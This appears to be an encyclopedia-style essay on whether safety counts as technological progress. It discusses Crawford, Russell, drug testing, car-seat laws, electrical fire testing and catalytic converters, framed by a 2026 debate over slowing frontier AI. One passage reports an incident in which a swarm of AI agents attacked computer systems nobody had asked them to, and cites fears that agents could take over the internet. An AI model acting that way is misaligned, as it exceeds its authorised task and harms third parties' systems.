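# Safety and technological progress: optimism, pessimism and complacency about risk

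## Background: technological progress, safety and attitudes to risk

Technological progress is improvement in what technology does for people. Over the last few centuries it has reduced the harm from fire, flood, famine and infectious disease, but it has also introduced dangers such as boiler explosions, factory accidents, car and plane crashes, toxic chemicals and radiation. Much work in engineering, medicine and law now aims to reduce these newer dangers. People have argued since at least the first railways about whether such work slows progress or is part of it. Some think it slows progress, though perhaps justifiably. Others count it as progress because they think a safer machine is a better machine.

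A separate argument is about how worried people should be. Anyone assessing a new technology has to judge how badly it might go wrong, then decide what, if anything, to do about it. The two sides are usually called optimists and pessimists, and each has an unflattering name for the other.

### What counts as progress

In the narrow sense, technological progress covers only power, speed and cost. A kettle that boils water in half the time and sells for less is progress in this sense. The broad sense also includes safety, so it counts a switch that cuts the current when the kettle boils dry, even though the switch makes the kettle slightly more expensive and no faster. Jason Crawford argues for the broad sense in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (2023), an essay on his blog The Roots of Progress. He treats the invention of the seat belt as part of progress in cars.

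Often the choice of sense makes no difference, because the new model is quicker, cheaper and safer. It matters when making a product safer also makes it slower or more expensive. Suppose a rule requires every manufacturer to fit the switch, and the price of the cheapest kettle rises by a tenth. In the narrow sense, the rule has set back progress in kettles. In the broad sense, we have to weigh the fires prevented against the extra money before we can tell, and we may still conclude that the rule was a mistake.

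Safety work means research, engineering, testing, rules and training meant to reduce the harm a technology does. The driving test is an example, because it keeps people off the road until they can handle a car. The definition depends on the purpose of the work, not its result. A bypass built to save drivers time is not safety work, even if it also keeps lorries away from a school. A warning label still counts if nobody reads it. The harm must also come from the technology itself. Developing a vaccine is ordinary medical progress, because the vaccine protects people from a disease, while checking it for side effects is safety work.

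In artificial intelligence (AI), capability means what a system can do, regardless of what anyone uses it for. A system that can write a good business letter in French has the same capability whether it writes for an exporter or a swindler.

When people in AI say "progress" without qualification, they mostly mean growth in capability, which is progress in the narrow sense. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems warned that the world has no tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They wanted the option of slowing this progress so that security and oversight could catch up, which means they did not count security and oversight as part of it.

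Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is less clear about what he means by progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked companies to slow the improvement of capabilities and added that this would not halt technical progress. He may only have meant that capabilities would keep improving, but more slowly. In the broad sense, however, progress would also include the safety research that companies did in the meantime, which would make his reassurance much stronger.

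Capability also differs from benefit. As the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today. Businesses would keep finding new uses for it. If progress means improvement in what technology does for people, some progress would continue even if capability stopped increasing. How much is unclear, because some of the benefits people hope for, such as new cures, may need more powerful systems than exist now.

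### From railways to AI

People have argued about speed and safety for at least two centuries. In March 1825, before steam locomotives carried passengers on a regular service anywhere, a writer in the *Quarterly Review* mocked the idea of carrying people at eighteen or twenty miles an hour, saying they would as soon let themselves be fired off on a military rocket. He hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Crawford cites him as an early example of opposition to new technology in the name of safety. That is fair with regard to the speed limit, but the reviewer had sober hopes for railways and wanted to distinguish them from what he saw as the fantasies of enthusiasts.

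That same spring a House of Commons committee examined a bill for a railway between Liverpool and Manchester. Its engineer, George Stephenson, had agreed with the company's directors to promise no more than ten miles an hour. He later recalled that any higher figure would "put a cross upon the concern". The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles relates in *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson* that Stephenson let slip under questioning that twelve was possible, and that the company's own lawyer hurried to have him explain that engines had reached it only as an experiment, over a short distance. The committee was still alarmed, and asked what would happen if an engine overturned at nine miles an hour. Counsel for the opponents, who included canal interests, promised to prove that a locomotive could not manage six. The railway's critics thus argued, sometimes in the same hearing, that it would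 be dangerously fast and that its engines were too weak to be useful.

After trials in which a locomotive reached 32 miles an hour, The Spectator declared in December 1829 that passengers could now travel safely at twice the speed of the best mail coach, and probably three times. The trials had shown that locomotives could go that fast, but they could hardly have shown that it was safe, which takes long experience of ordinary running to establish. At the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830, a locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson, and a train then carried him seventeen miles in twenty-five minutes, or about forty miles an hour.

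The question is pressing in 2026 because the people setting the pace of AI development have asked for it to slow. When Amodei published his call for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asked for limits again, within hours of one another, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Opponents saw an attack on a thriving industry. Raj's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (2026) quotes President Trump, who granted that the country should act prudently, "but that doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry". David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's later plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford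 and their small rivals cannot. By early December the industry had signed a voluntary accord with Trump, as AP noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but Congress had passed no law to slow AI development.

### Why the two questions are separate

Whether safety work is part of progress depends partly on what counts as an improvement, and partly on the factual question of whether making a technology safer helps or hinders making it faster, cheaper and more powerful. What attitude to take towards risk depends on how likely a disaster is, how large it would be, and whether anyone can do much to prevent it.

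Amodei and Jensen Huang disagree about AI even though they seem to agree that safety and progress are compatible. Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips run many of the leading AI models. In September 2026 he complained that panic about AI had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, as NDTV reported in *"Hoax"* (2026). Amodei rejects that choice too. He wants AI companies to compete on safety, and he expects progress to seem fast even at the slower pace he proposes.

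Amodei and Huang disagree about the danger. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He cites an incident earlier in the year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to Raj, Huang regards predictions about the future of AI as ungrounded in science and says that companies that feel out of control can slow down by themselves. Both men have a financial stake in the answer. To judge which of them is right about the agents, one would have to know what such agents can do, how often they go wrong and how well their developers can stop them, none of which can be learned from what the two men agree on about progress.

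Conversely, someone can regard a slowdown as a plain loss of progress and still want to be able to impose one, because the danger looks large enough to justify that loss. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, come close to this position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026). They warn that slower AI could delay cures and mean less of the cheap labour that robots might provide. But they want the United States to prepare now for a possible slowdown of automated AI research, starting with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

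### Optimists, pessimists and complacent optimists

An optimist about a technology expects it to turn out well on the whole. A pessimist expects it to do serious harm, perhaps more harm than good. A complacent optimist expects a good outcome and therefore sees little need to work on the risks. Ordinary usage is looser, and some people call themselves optimists mainly because they have decided to work for a good outcome whatever the odds (prescriptive optimism), rather than because they expect one (descriptive optimism).

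Critics coined the phrase "complacent optimist" to describe others, and nobody in the AI dispute seems keen to claim it. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), which welcomed the failure of the slowdown, credited Trump with "genuine optimism" and added that his approach included safeguards. Crawford, himself a champion of technology, used "complacent" in 2023 when addressing fellow enthusiasts, to describe those who dismiss the risks of AI and play down the need for safety. He used "defeatist pessimism" for the opposite attitude of expecting a bad outcome and seeing no use in looking for remedies. Pessimists do not choose that name either, and Amodei lists "doomerism" among the accusations made against his company.

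Labels such as "complacent" attribute both a forecast and a failing to someone. An airline passenger who expects to land safely is an optimist, but hardly a complacent one if the expectation rests on the work of mechanics, pilots and air traffic controllers. To establish complacency, a critic has to show that someone neglects a risk that deserves attention, and that their optimism is the reason.

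"Pessimist" is also ambiguous. It can mean someone who doubts that a machine will work or someone who fears what it will do if it works, and both views were heard in the committee room in 1825. Crawford thinks that the public ignored warnings about AI for years because most people did not believe the technology would amount to much, and that they needed almost no persuading to fear it once they saw a working demonstration. Many of those who now fear AI most also expect the most from it. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's article on his blog, wrote that he loves AI technology but sees a substantial chance of it killing most people on Earth within the next decade or two by designing viruses.

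## Is safety part of technological progress? The argument and the objections

Crawford made his fullest case for the broad sense of progress in 2022. He posted *Draft for comment: Towards a philosophy of safety* for readers to criticise, then published a revised essay that addressed some of their complaints. His core argument is that, all else being equal, safer lives are better lives, so a safer technology is a better technology. Since technological progress means that technology gets better, a gain in safety is progress.

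The argument is weakest in moving from lives to technology, because a machine can make one person safer while making another less safe. One reader of the draft mentioned weapons, which protect one side by harming the other, and suggested that Crawford speak only of the user's safety. But by that standard, a very heavy car would count as safer because it protects the people inside, even though it is worse for anyone it hits. Most of us would want to know how it affects pedestrians before calling it a safer car. The argument works better if it counts everyone the technology affects. People would still disagree about whose safety is worth having in the case of weapons, and no definition of progress will settle that.

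Crawford also appeals to history. Inventors developed the railway air brake and the sprinkler system mainly to prevent deaths. The safety lamp, safety razor, safety match and safety pin all have the word in their names, and the modern bicycle first went on sale as the "safety bicycle". Older machines gained safety features as they developed, such as guards on machine tools and pressure valves on steam engines. A century ago, companies sold new drugs after little or no testing, sometimes not even on animals. They now run long trials in several stages, which cost money and delay the drugs. Crawford thinks it would be wrong to call these trials opposed to pharmaceutical progress, because better testing is part of that progress.

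### Three meanings of "part of"

Crawford called safety a "part" of progress in the draft and a "dimension" of it in the revised essay. "Dimension" is more precise, because "part of" can mean at least three things and his arguments do not all support the same meaning.

The claim that safety is part of technological progress can mean that safety is one of the goods that make up progress, as flavour is one of the things that make a meal good. The argument from safer lives supports this meaning and doesn't depend on historical evidence, because even if nobody had ever invented a safety device, inventing one would be an improvement.

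The claim that safety is part of technological progress can also mean that safety is a branch of engineering, part of technologists' ordinary work. The lamps and air brakes are good evidence for this. Crawford adds that the people who develop a technology are usually the first who can see its dangers. His example is the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who had the idea of using gene editing to build a gene drive, a way of spreading an altered gene through a wild population. Esvelt thought through how somebody might misuse it before he told even George Church, the geneticist he mostly worked with. Another reader of *Draft for comment* complained that people in AI safety spend their energy reinventing methods that the builders of bridges, rockets and reactors refined long ago. If that is right, safety is a branch of engineering that some programmers have yet to learn. But the fact that something is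 a branch of engineering does not show that its product is good, since engineers have also put great skill into making slot machines hard to leave.

Or it can mean that safety is a condition for further progress, because the public stops consenting to an unsafe technology. In his 2023 essay on The Roots of Progress, Crawford warned fellow enthusiasts that a worried public would adopt some plan for AI whether or not the enthusiasts liked it. If nobody offered a plan that let development continue, AI could end up like nuclear power, where by his account regulators approve nothing and progress stalls for decades. This political prediction does not hold for every technology. People bought the first cars even though the cars had neither seat belts nor turn signals.

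Safety also depends on progress. Crawford points out that general progress protects people from dangers nobody has foreseen. For example, a cure for cancer would guard against carcinogens that industry has not yet introduced, and wealth helps people withstand most kinds of shock. So even someone who cared only about safety would have a reason to want progress in the narrow sense.

### How invention changes a trade-off

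Treating safety as a dimension shows more exactly when it conflicts with other aims. Any lamp design has a certain brightness, price and chance of setting fire to the house. One design beats another outright if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The designs that no available alternative beats outright form what economists call the Pareto frontier, after Vilfredo Pareto. On the frontier, a designer can gain in one respect only by losing in another. Lamps that fall short of the frontier can be made safer without making them dimmer or more expensive, by removing waste or bad workmanship.

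A Victorian householder with good gas fittings had to trade light against safety. Adding burners put more open flame near the curtains, and removing them made the room safer but darker. Crawford notes that the electric light bulb was brighter, more convenient and more pleasant than oil or gas, and it also reduced the risk of fire. The bulb was therefore beyond the old frontier, which was the limit on how much light and safety a lamp could provide together.

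The frontier describes what is possible, which may differ from what people install. Crawford's *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, describes how electricity at first increased the number of fires, because of exposed wiring and badly made heaters, until insurers began to pay for testing. A household that replaced good gas fittings with bad wiring got better light but was less safe.

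When a new design improves on the old one and isn't worse in any way, anyone who values both light and safety has to call it progress. Otherwise, we need to know how much light or money safety is worth. Invention doesn't end this problem permanently, because once everybody has electric light, somebody still has to decide how much to spend on insulation.

### How much safety to buy

The word "progress" helps little with that decision. Suppose, for example, that a regulator delays every new drug by a year for a test that catches all the bad ones. A good drug saves 1,000 lives a year, and a bad one would kill 20,000 people before doctors stopped prescribing it.

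If one candidate in ten is bad, the test prevents 2,000 expected deaths per candidate (a tenth of 20,000). It also causes 900, because nine candidates in ten are good and their patients wait a year, but it prevents enough deaths to be well worth having. If only one candidate in fifty is bad, the same test prevents 400 deaths and causes 980, so it causes more deaths than it prevents. In general, if a share *p* of candidates is bad, the test prevents 20,000*p* deaths and causes 1,000(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one in 21, or a little under 5%.

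The regulator can also choose a different test. Suppose a six-month test catches only 80% of the bad drugs, and somebody later invents a three-month test that catches them all.

| Share of bad drugs | Test | Deaths prevented | Lives lost to delay | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12 months, catches all | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 10 | 6 months, catches 80% | 1,600 | 450 | 1,150 |
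| 1 in 10 | 3 months, catches all | 2,000 | 225 | 1,775 |
| 1 in 50 | 12 months, catches all | 400 | 980 | −580 |
| 1 in 50 | 6 months, catches 80% | 320 | 490 | −170 |
| 1 in 50 | 3 months, catches all | 400 | 245 | 155 |

Even when bad drugs are common, the less thorough test does slightly better than the year-long one, because the year-long test prevents 400 more deaths but its extra delay causes 450. The three-month test is like the light bulb. It beats the year-long test outright and makes testing worthwhile even where bad drugs are rare.

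Real regulators do not know *p*, and they hear much more about one kind of mistake than the other. As Crawford notes, people blame the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for deaths from a harmful drug it approved, but not for deaths that a drug it blocked would have prevented. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls these unnoticed deaths the "invisible graveyard". A reader of the draft argued that the FDA had made Americans less safe in this way, because without it they could have had covid vaccines by spring 2020. In a pandemic, delaying a good vaccine by a year leads to far more than 1,000 deaths, so it makes sense to accept a higher chance of approving a bad one. The reader's claim about 2020 depends on how many of the candidate vaccines would have turned out harmful or useless, which nobody could know without some testing.

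Crawford accepts that societies sometimes pursue too much safety and sometimes too little. He thinks airport screening and the ethics review of research cause far more trouble than they are worth, while laboratories may do too little to keep dangerous germs from escaping. He was less careful in the draft, where he wrote that there was "no reason to stop improving as long as the risk is greater than zero" for car accidents, pandemics and wildfires. One reader objected that safety has diminishing returns like everything else, and that people who think every little bit helps end up with nonsensical rules and needless costs. In the revised essay, Crawford wrote instead that while any risk remains, there is more progress to be made. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't imply that reducing the risk further is always worthwhile.

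### Crawford's two statements about trade-offs

The 2022 essay says plainly that safety trades off against speed and cost. In the later book, however, Crawford denies that dealing with the harms of technology means trading health and safety against progress: "There is no such tradeoff, because health and safety are a part of progress." Later in the same chapter, he grants that drugs would reach the market faster without testing, and that the "velocity" of new drugs trades off against their safety.

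These statements are consistent. In his view, safety can conflict with speed, because both are dimensions of progress, but not with progress as a whole, which already includes safety. He says that we give up some speed for some safety to get the most progress in human health, as a cook might use less salt and more lemon to get a better soup.

But adding more lemon doesn't always improve a soup, even when lemon belongs in it, and the phrase "no such tradeoff" can lead readers to assume that more safety is always better. In the invented example, when one drug in fifty is bad, the year-long test makes drugs safer but leaves more people dead. By Crawford's own standard of human health, the test sets progress back. His denial of a tradeoff holds for safety measures whose benefits outweigh their harms, but whether a measure meets that condition is usually what people disagree about.

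### Is the claim true by definition?

A sceptic could say that Crawford is right only because of how he defines progress. If progress means improvement in everything people value, it includes safety, but also beauty, privacy and quiet. The sceptic can keep the narrow sense of progress, call safety a worthy aim that sometimes justifies slowing it, and still agree with Crawford about each particular technology, whether a drug or a kettle.

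Most of this is right. The choice of word cannot settle whether to run the year-long test, but it does affect which gains and losses people remember to count. Someone who measures pharmaceutical progress by the number of new drugs a year will record the delay from testing as a loss and may leave out the poisonings that testing prevented. The narrow sense, though, gives people a name for the thing they may want to slow down, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. Either usage is fine if the speaker says which one they mean.

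Another objection, from a reader of the draft, was that safety is only one method of achieving progress, by reducing risks and costs, and is no more a goal of progress than a seat belt is a goal of fast transport. This confuses the device with its result. Passengers want seat belts because they want to arrive alive, which matters to them at least as much as arriving early.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a stronger claim about AI. He has pointed out that when civil engineers talk about building a bridge, they mean one that stays up. In the same way, he thinks a machine that acts against the interests of the people it serves is a failure as AI, however clever it is, and that preventing this is part of the field's aim. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes him comparing the problem of giving machines the right values to containment in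 nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers regard as an intrinsic part of their work. In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he answers the charge that people who worry about AI are Luddites by asking whether fusion researchers are Luddites when they point out the need for containment.

For Crawford, safety is one dimension among several, and a designer may give up a little of it for something else. Russell's bridge has to meet a minimum standard of safety before anyone discusses its other merits. His view is closer to how people think about disasters, since no saving on steel would make up for a collapse. But engineers still choose how strong a flood or how heavy a load to design for, and a stronger bridge costs more, so they have to weigh safety against cost when they set the minimum.

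The comparison is also too favorable to AI in one respect. A bridge that falls down can't carry traffic, and a fusion reaction that escapes its containment soon stops, so builders in both fields have to solve these problems before they have anything to sell. An AI system, by contrast, can be useful and profitable for years despite a small chance that it will do something terrible. Its developers may therefore have much less reason to treat safety as part of their job, even if Russell is right that they should.

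Russell (2024), in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, comes close to admitting this. He calls "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because the phrase suggests that AI systems arrive like an alien spaceship and somebody else then has to make them harmless. He wants developers to build systems from parts they understand, so that they can show in advance that the result is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. He says AI companies object that nobody could make such confident statements about their products, and he replies that the companies chose the kind of technology that makes this impossible. He compares them to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aeroplanes and, when the regulator asks for proof that the birds will not eat passengers or drop them in the ocean, lobbies Congress and gets the regulations abolished.

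Russell has a fair point that safety may depend on which kind of machine an industry chose to develop years earlier, in which case testing at the end can't supply it. But in his joke, the aeroplane had already flown when investors turned to birds, whereas he conceded that his own alternative, machines designed to be uncertain about what people want and to defer to them, was not ready to replace ChatGPT. Until something like them is ready, saying that unsafe AI is not really AI does not give developers anything safer to build.

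### When a safety rule costs more than it saves

Several readers of the draft thought Crawford had said too little about exaggerated demands for safety. He later said more in a 2023 essay on The Roots of Progress, where he blames an obsession with safety for stunting nuclear power, delaying lifesaving treatments and making it harder to have children. He also describes coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which people who sincerely fear a product ally with firms that want to keep out competitors.

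Laws on child car seats provide some evidence for the remark about children. American states began to require the seats in 1977 and have repeatedly raised the age at which children can stop using them. Many cars cannot fit three in the back, so parents of two small children may need a bigger car before they have a third. Nickerson and Solomon (2024), in *Car Seats as Contraception*, estimated that the laws saved 57 children from dying in crashes in 2017 and led to 8,000 fewer births that year. They estimated that there had been 145,000 fewer births since 1980. That total is about one in every 1,150 Americans who would otherwise have been born in the period, according to *On car seats as contraception*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

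An earlier version, *Car Seats as Contraception* (Nickerson and Solomon, 2020), used census surveys to work out when women had given birth, and compared families whose children were the same ages but who lived under different car-seat laws. A woman aged 18 to 35 with two children had a 9.36% chance of giving birth in a given year. That chance was 0.73 percentage points lower, or about one birth in thirteen, if the law required seats for both children. The paper found no such drop among families without a car, or where only one child needed a seat. Some couples only postponed a birth, but the paper estimated that 71% of the drop was permanent. The evidence that the laws saved lives was weaker. The most favourable estimate was 140 deaths prevented in 2017, and most of the tests could not rule out zero.

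That low figure fits earlier research. The economist Steven Levitt studied fatal crashes from 1975 to 2003 and found that for children aged two to six, child seats were no better than ordinary seat belts at preventing deaths. Jones and Ziebarth (2014), in *Successful Scientific Replication and Extension of Levitt (2008)*, reproduced his result almost exactly and extended it to 2011. The US road safety agency credits child seats with saving more than 6,000 lives between 1975 and 2003, but a seat can save a child who would otherwise have been unrestrained even if a belt would have worked as well. Jones told Ohio State University that the laws had probably reduced deaths, though by less than most parents would assume. The study did not cover injuries, which may also have fallen.

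The estimate of lost births is more open to doubt. Robert VerBruggen reviewed the working paper in the Institute for Family Studies' *This item in your back seat might reduce the number of kids you have*. He thought the design careful, but was puzzled that single mothers seemed more likely to have a third child when the first two needed seats, and wondered whether there was a mistake. He also noted that household surveys miss children who live elsewhere, for instance with a divorced father. The blogger jefftk (2020), in *Three car seats?*, doubted the mechanism. He had fitted three narrow seats, at about $50 each, across the back of a Toyota Corolla and a Honda Fit, and did not believe that such a mild hassle could change the size of many families. Parents who have never heard of narrow seats might still be put off, but his objection makes the size of the effect harder to believe. The journal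 version has the same headline figures as the draft, and they won't be secure until they are independently replicated.

If the figures are roughly right, the laws prevented about 140 births for every child they saved. VerBruggen says that the two are not morally comparable, and that he would much rather decide against another child than see one of his own die. How bad the prevented births are depends largely on whether a person who never comes to exist has lost anything. If only the parents count, the loss is far smaller, since a couple put off by the price of a minivan presumably valued a third child at less than that price. But the laws also imposed that cost on the families who did buy a minivan.

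None of this refutes the claim that safety is one of the goods that make up progress, and the seats did good by saving 57 children. But the study gives us reason not to conclude that a rule is progress just because it makes people safer. It also suggests that a better rule was available. If seats add little to belts after the age of two, states could have stopped requiring seats at a lower age and lost little of the safety. Nickerson and Solomon estimate that lowering the age limit from eight to four would lead the average woman to have 0.0076 more children.

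### Laws, customs and things left unbuilt

Another objection is that laws, such as those requiring car seats, are not technologies. Crawford insists that much of safety comes from law, training and custom. Roads became safer through air bags and divided highways, but also through driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving. Factory workers often refused goggles and hard hats because they were inconvenient. Employers took more care after new laws made them compensate injured workers, which gave them a financial reason to prevent accidents. Perhaps, then, people became safer because of social progress rather than technological progress.

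Whether safety is part of technological progress depends on what we mean by "part of". A driving licence is not engineering, so it does not support the claim that safety is a branch of engineering. But if technological progress is improvement in what technology does for people, the licence contributes to it, because the same car kills fewer people when the driver knows how to drive. In practice, legal rules and technical work are hard to separate. American law began to require safety tests for drugs in 1938, but scientists needed another two decades to learn how to do them well. The catalytic converter reached ordinary cars because clean-air laws forced manufacturers to find a way to reduce exhaust pollution.

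Declining to build something is harder to see as progress. If a country bans a dangerous kind of experiment, nobody's life gets better than it was the day before. Preventing a loss may be worth far more than most inventions, but the ban leaves technology where it was. The broad sense only requires us to count the harm avoided when we compare the world with the ban to the world without it, not to call the ban itself progress.

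Crawford rejects any general slowdown, as well as bans on whole fields of research. In *Draft for comment* he argues that a ban should be either narrow or temporary. His example of a narrow ban is one on experiments that try to make germs more dangerous, since the risks are large and obvious and biology can advance without them. A temporary ban should last until researchers reach a stated goal, as when geneticists paused some experiments until the Asilomar conference of 1975 could agree on precautions. Both limits reduce the harm a mistaken ban can do. A narrower ban can block fewer useful discoveries, and a ban with a stated goal gives people a reason to work on the precautions that would end it.

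One of the draft's readers took the case against bans further, quoting the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Wildavsky argued that people become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a society that demands proof of safety before any trial gives up its chance to reduce existing dangers. Crawford largely agreed, but replied that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, and that the worse the possible disaster, the more people have to plan ahead. This exception is large because it covers AI and engineered germs, the two technologies that worry him most.

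His limits on bans are also harder to apply than they sound. A narrow ban requires separating dangerous experiments from useful ones, which is easier for a particular virus than for a general-purpose technology. A temporary ban can last indefinitely if its goal is vague or out of reach. A technology can also stall without a ban. When a reader of the draft suggested that strict regulation of nuclear power had at least slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, Crawford answered that the regulation had in effect halted the industry in the United States. Without it, he thought, Americans would have had plenty of cheap, clean power, and weapons would not have spread much faster. If the reader was right about the weapons, the regulation made people somewhat safer, and a defender of the broad sense would have to estimate how much safer before calling it a setback.

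## How technologies became safer, and how the added safety was used

For most of history, people made a technology safer only after it had hurt somebody, by working out the cause of the accident and devising a remedy. The newer way is to test a product for possible harm before people use it. Crawford thinks the older way was understandable when science was less advanced, and justifiable when infectious disease and ordinary fires were killing so many people anyway. In three of his histories, the older way slowly turned into the newer one. He chose them to give engineers and chemists some of the credit that usually goes to campaigners and lawmakers, so they are all successes and don't show how often a remedy came too late or never came.

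### Electrical fires

Early electrical fires cost American insurers heavily, in buildings they had thought safe. Some suspected a wave of arson, but by the early 1890s investigators had traced the fires to electricity. One insurance executive pointed out that petroleum had caused some of the greatest fires of the 1850s, before people understood it well enough to write rules for using it safely. He proposed doing the same for electricity.

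The insurance companies sponsored a testing organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories (UL). Its staff measured the thickness of the copper, rubber and cotton in a wire, bent and stretched it, and put it in water to see whether current leaked out. They checked that an electric stove switched off at the set temperature. They also misused products on purpose, as a careless owner might, or a boy who liked poking small objects into machines. One manufacturer planned to sell a toaster for ten cents (a few dollars in today's money). The testers stood it on a pine board with a square of asbestos in place of the bread, and it was in flames within six minutes.

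A manufacturer could have submitted a safe toaster for testing and then sold unsafe ones, so UL also bought goods on the open market and inspected hundreds of factories. Buyers came to trust UL's label enough to pay significantly more for goods that carried it, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests. By 1923 UL had tested over 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling more than half a billion items a year.

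The arrangement worked partly because insurers had to pay for fire damage. Testing saved them money by preventing fires, so they had a reason to find out what caused fires and to keep paying for inspections after the public lost interest.

### Drugs

Testing whether a toaster is dangerous is easier than testing whether a drug is, because testers can destroy the toaster. In 1902 American researchers began testing food preservatives on people. Twelve young men, nicknamed the "Poison Squad", volunteered to eat meals containing high levels of borax, formaldehyde and other preservatives. The researchers recorded their weight, temperature and pulse, examined their blood and excreta, and asked them about symptoms. The tests produced only a vague description of the symptoms and a rough range for the harmful dose. Nobody had yet discovered the need for vitamins, so researchers could not always tell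 whether a chemical or a poor diet had made someone ill.

In 1937 over 100 people died from a toxic medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide before FDA agents could track down the remaining supplies. A 1938 law required companies to run safety tests but did not specify how many animals to use, of which species, or for how long. Pharmacologists, chemists and pathologists at the FDA worked out these details, so taxpayers funded the method that companies then paid to apply.

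The FDA scientists published their guidelines in 1959. Their standard measure of toxicity was the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, because estimates of it are the easiest to reproduce. A patient would care more about the dose that kills one person in a thousand, but a test on twenty rats cannot find that dose, and one frail rat could badly distort the estimate.

The guidelines asked for at least three species, including one that was not a rodent. If the lethal dose relative to body weight was roughly the same in all of them, testers could assume it was similar in humans. If it varied, they were to rely on the species most like humans in its biochemistry or ancestry, or on the most sensitive species if they didn't know which was most like humans. A long-term study needed at least 15 to 20 rats of each sex and six dogs at each dose. The study had to last six months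 in dogs and a year in rats if patients would take the drug regularly. A company had to run the tests even if its new drug resembled an old one, because a small change in a molecule can greatly change its effects.

### Car exhaust

A medical journal warned about the dangers of car exhaust in 1923. Twenty years later, smog in Los Angeles was making people's eyes water and making them cough in the streets. In 1954 Eugene Houdry, an engineer who had developed ways of refining oil with catalysts, demonstrated a small box of coated ceramic rods that turned harmful exhaust gases into carbon dioxide and water. Ordinary cars did not have similar devices for another two decades.

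Part of the reason is probably that a driver who buys a cleaner car still breathes everybody else's exhaust. Nobody was in the position of the fire insurers, who saved money whenever the problem got smaller. In the 1960s California and the federal government passed laws requiring drastic cuts in emissions, and the car companies began an intense research programme.

To reduce pollution from cars, engineers started with the engine. About 20% of the hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) leaked from the crankcase and another 20% from the fuel tank and carburettor. Engineers found ways to feed both back into the engine. The rest came out of the tailpipe, along with all the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Adjusting the spark timing reduced these tailpipe emissions but used more fuel. General Motors also tried steam cars, but they got less than about ten miles to the gallon and took minutes to warm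 up.

The catalytic converter did better once engineers found catalysts that lasted. Only platinum, palladium and rhodium passed all the tests, and miners had to dig about a ton of rock to get enough metal for each car. In one early design, the ceramic pellets that carried the metal wrecked the engine when it sucked them in. Engineers fixed such problems and put pellet converters into production cars. They later replaced the pellets with a honeycomb of small channels, which took up less space and let the exhaust flow more freely.

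By 1975 catalytic converters were standard on new American cars, but they removed only hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Removing these pollutants requires adding oxygen, which works best when the engine burns a lean mixture, with plenty of air. Removing nitrogen oxides requires taking oxygen away, which works best with a rich mixture, with little air. A converter can do both well only in a narrow range between the two. To keep the engine in that range, engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and had a computer adjust the fuel based on its readings. Cars with this system went on sale in 1981. By the early 1980s emissions of nitrogen oxides were 76% below the levels of the 1960s, and those of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were 96% below.

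It was the first time a computer had controlled anything in a car, and it helped to replace the carburettor with computer-controlled fuel injection. So a pollution rule, which would count as a cost under the narrow sense of progress, also hastened a better way of running engines. Carmakers might well have put computers in cars a few years later anyway, as electronics became cheaper, but the rule gave them a reason to do it sooner.

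### Precautions before any accident

Before the Asilomar conference of 1975, geneticists voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, but they worried that the technique might create dangerous germs. The pause lasted about eight months. At the conference, the scientists agreed on a scale of risk levels and on safety procedures for each level. The US National Institutes of Health based its official guidelines on their recommendations.

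We can't tell whether the procedures prevented a disaster or the experiments were less dangerous than people feared. Either way, the precaution was easy to take. The technique had not left the laboratory, so a short pause took nothing away from patients or customers. The people who had to stop were few enough that most could attend a single conference, and they needed only procedures, not a new invention. When the precaution is itself an invention, such as a faster way to make vaccines, developing it before the risky technology is called differential technology development.

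Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, correctly warned early on that bacteria could evolve resistance to it, but doctors still massively overprescribed antibiotics. A prescription might help the patient who received it, whereas resistance would mostly harm other people, years later. Scientists at Asilomar asked a few laboratories to wait, but using antibiotics sparingly would have required restraint from doctors and patients everywhere, for as long as the drugs were in use.

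Some dangers come without warning. People cannot see or feel X-rays, and at first nobody guessed that they might be harmful. Testing before use finds the dangers that testers think to look for, so even a careful society will discover others by accident.

Learning from accidents works only if enough people survive to apply the lesson, so it would not help if, as some people believe, there will be no second try with AI. People also have to be able to find the cause. Some insurers blamed arsonists for fires even though they could compare one burnt building with another. Finding the cause is much harder when the harm appears slowly, or when several causes produce the same symptoms, as with the underfed subjects of early toxicity tests.

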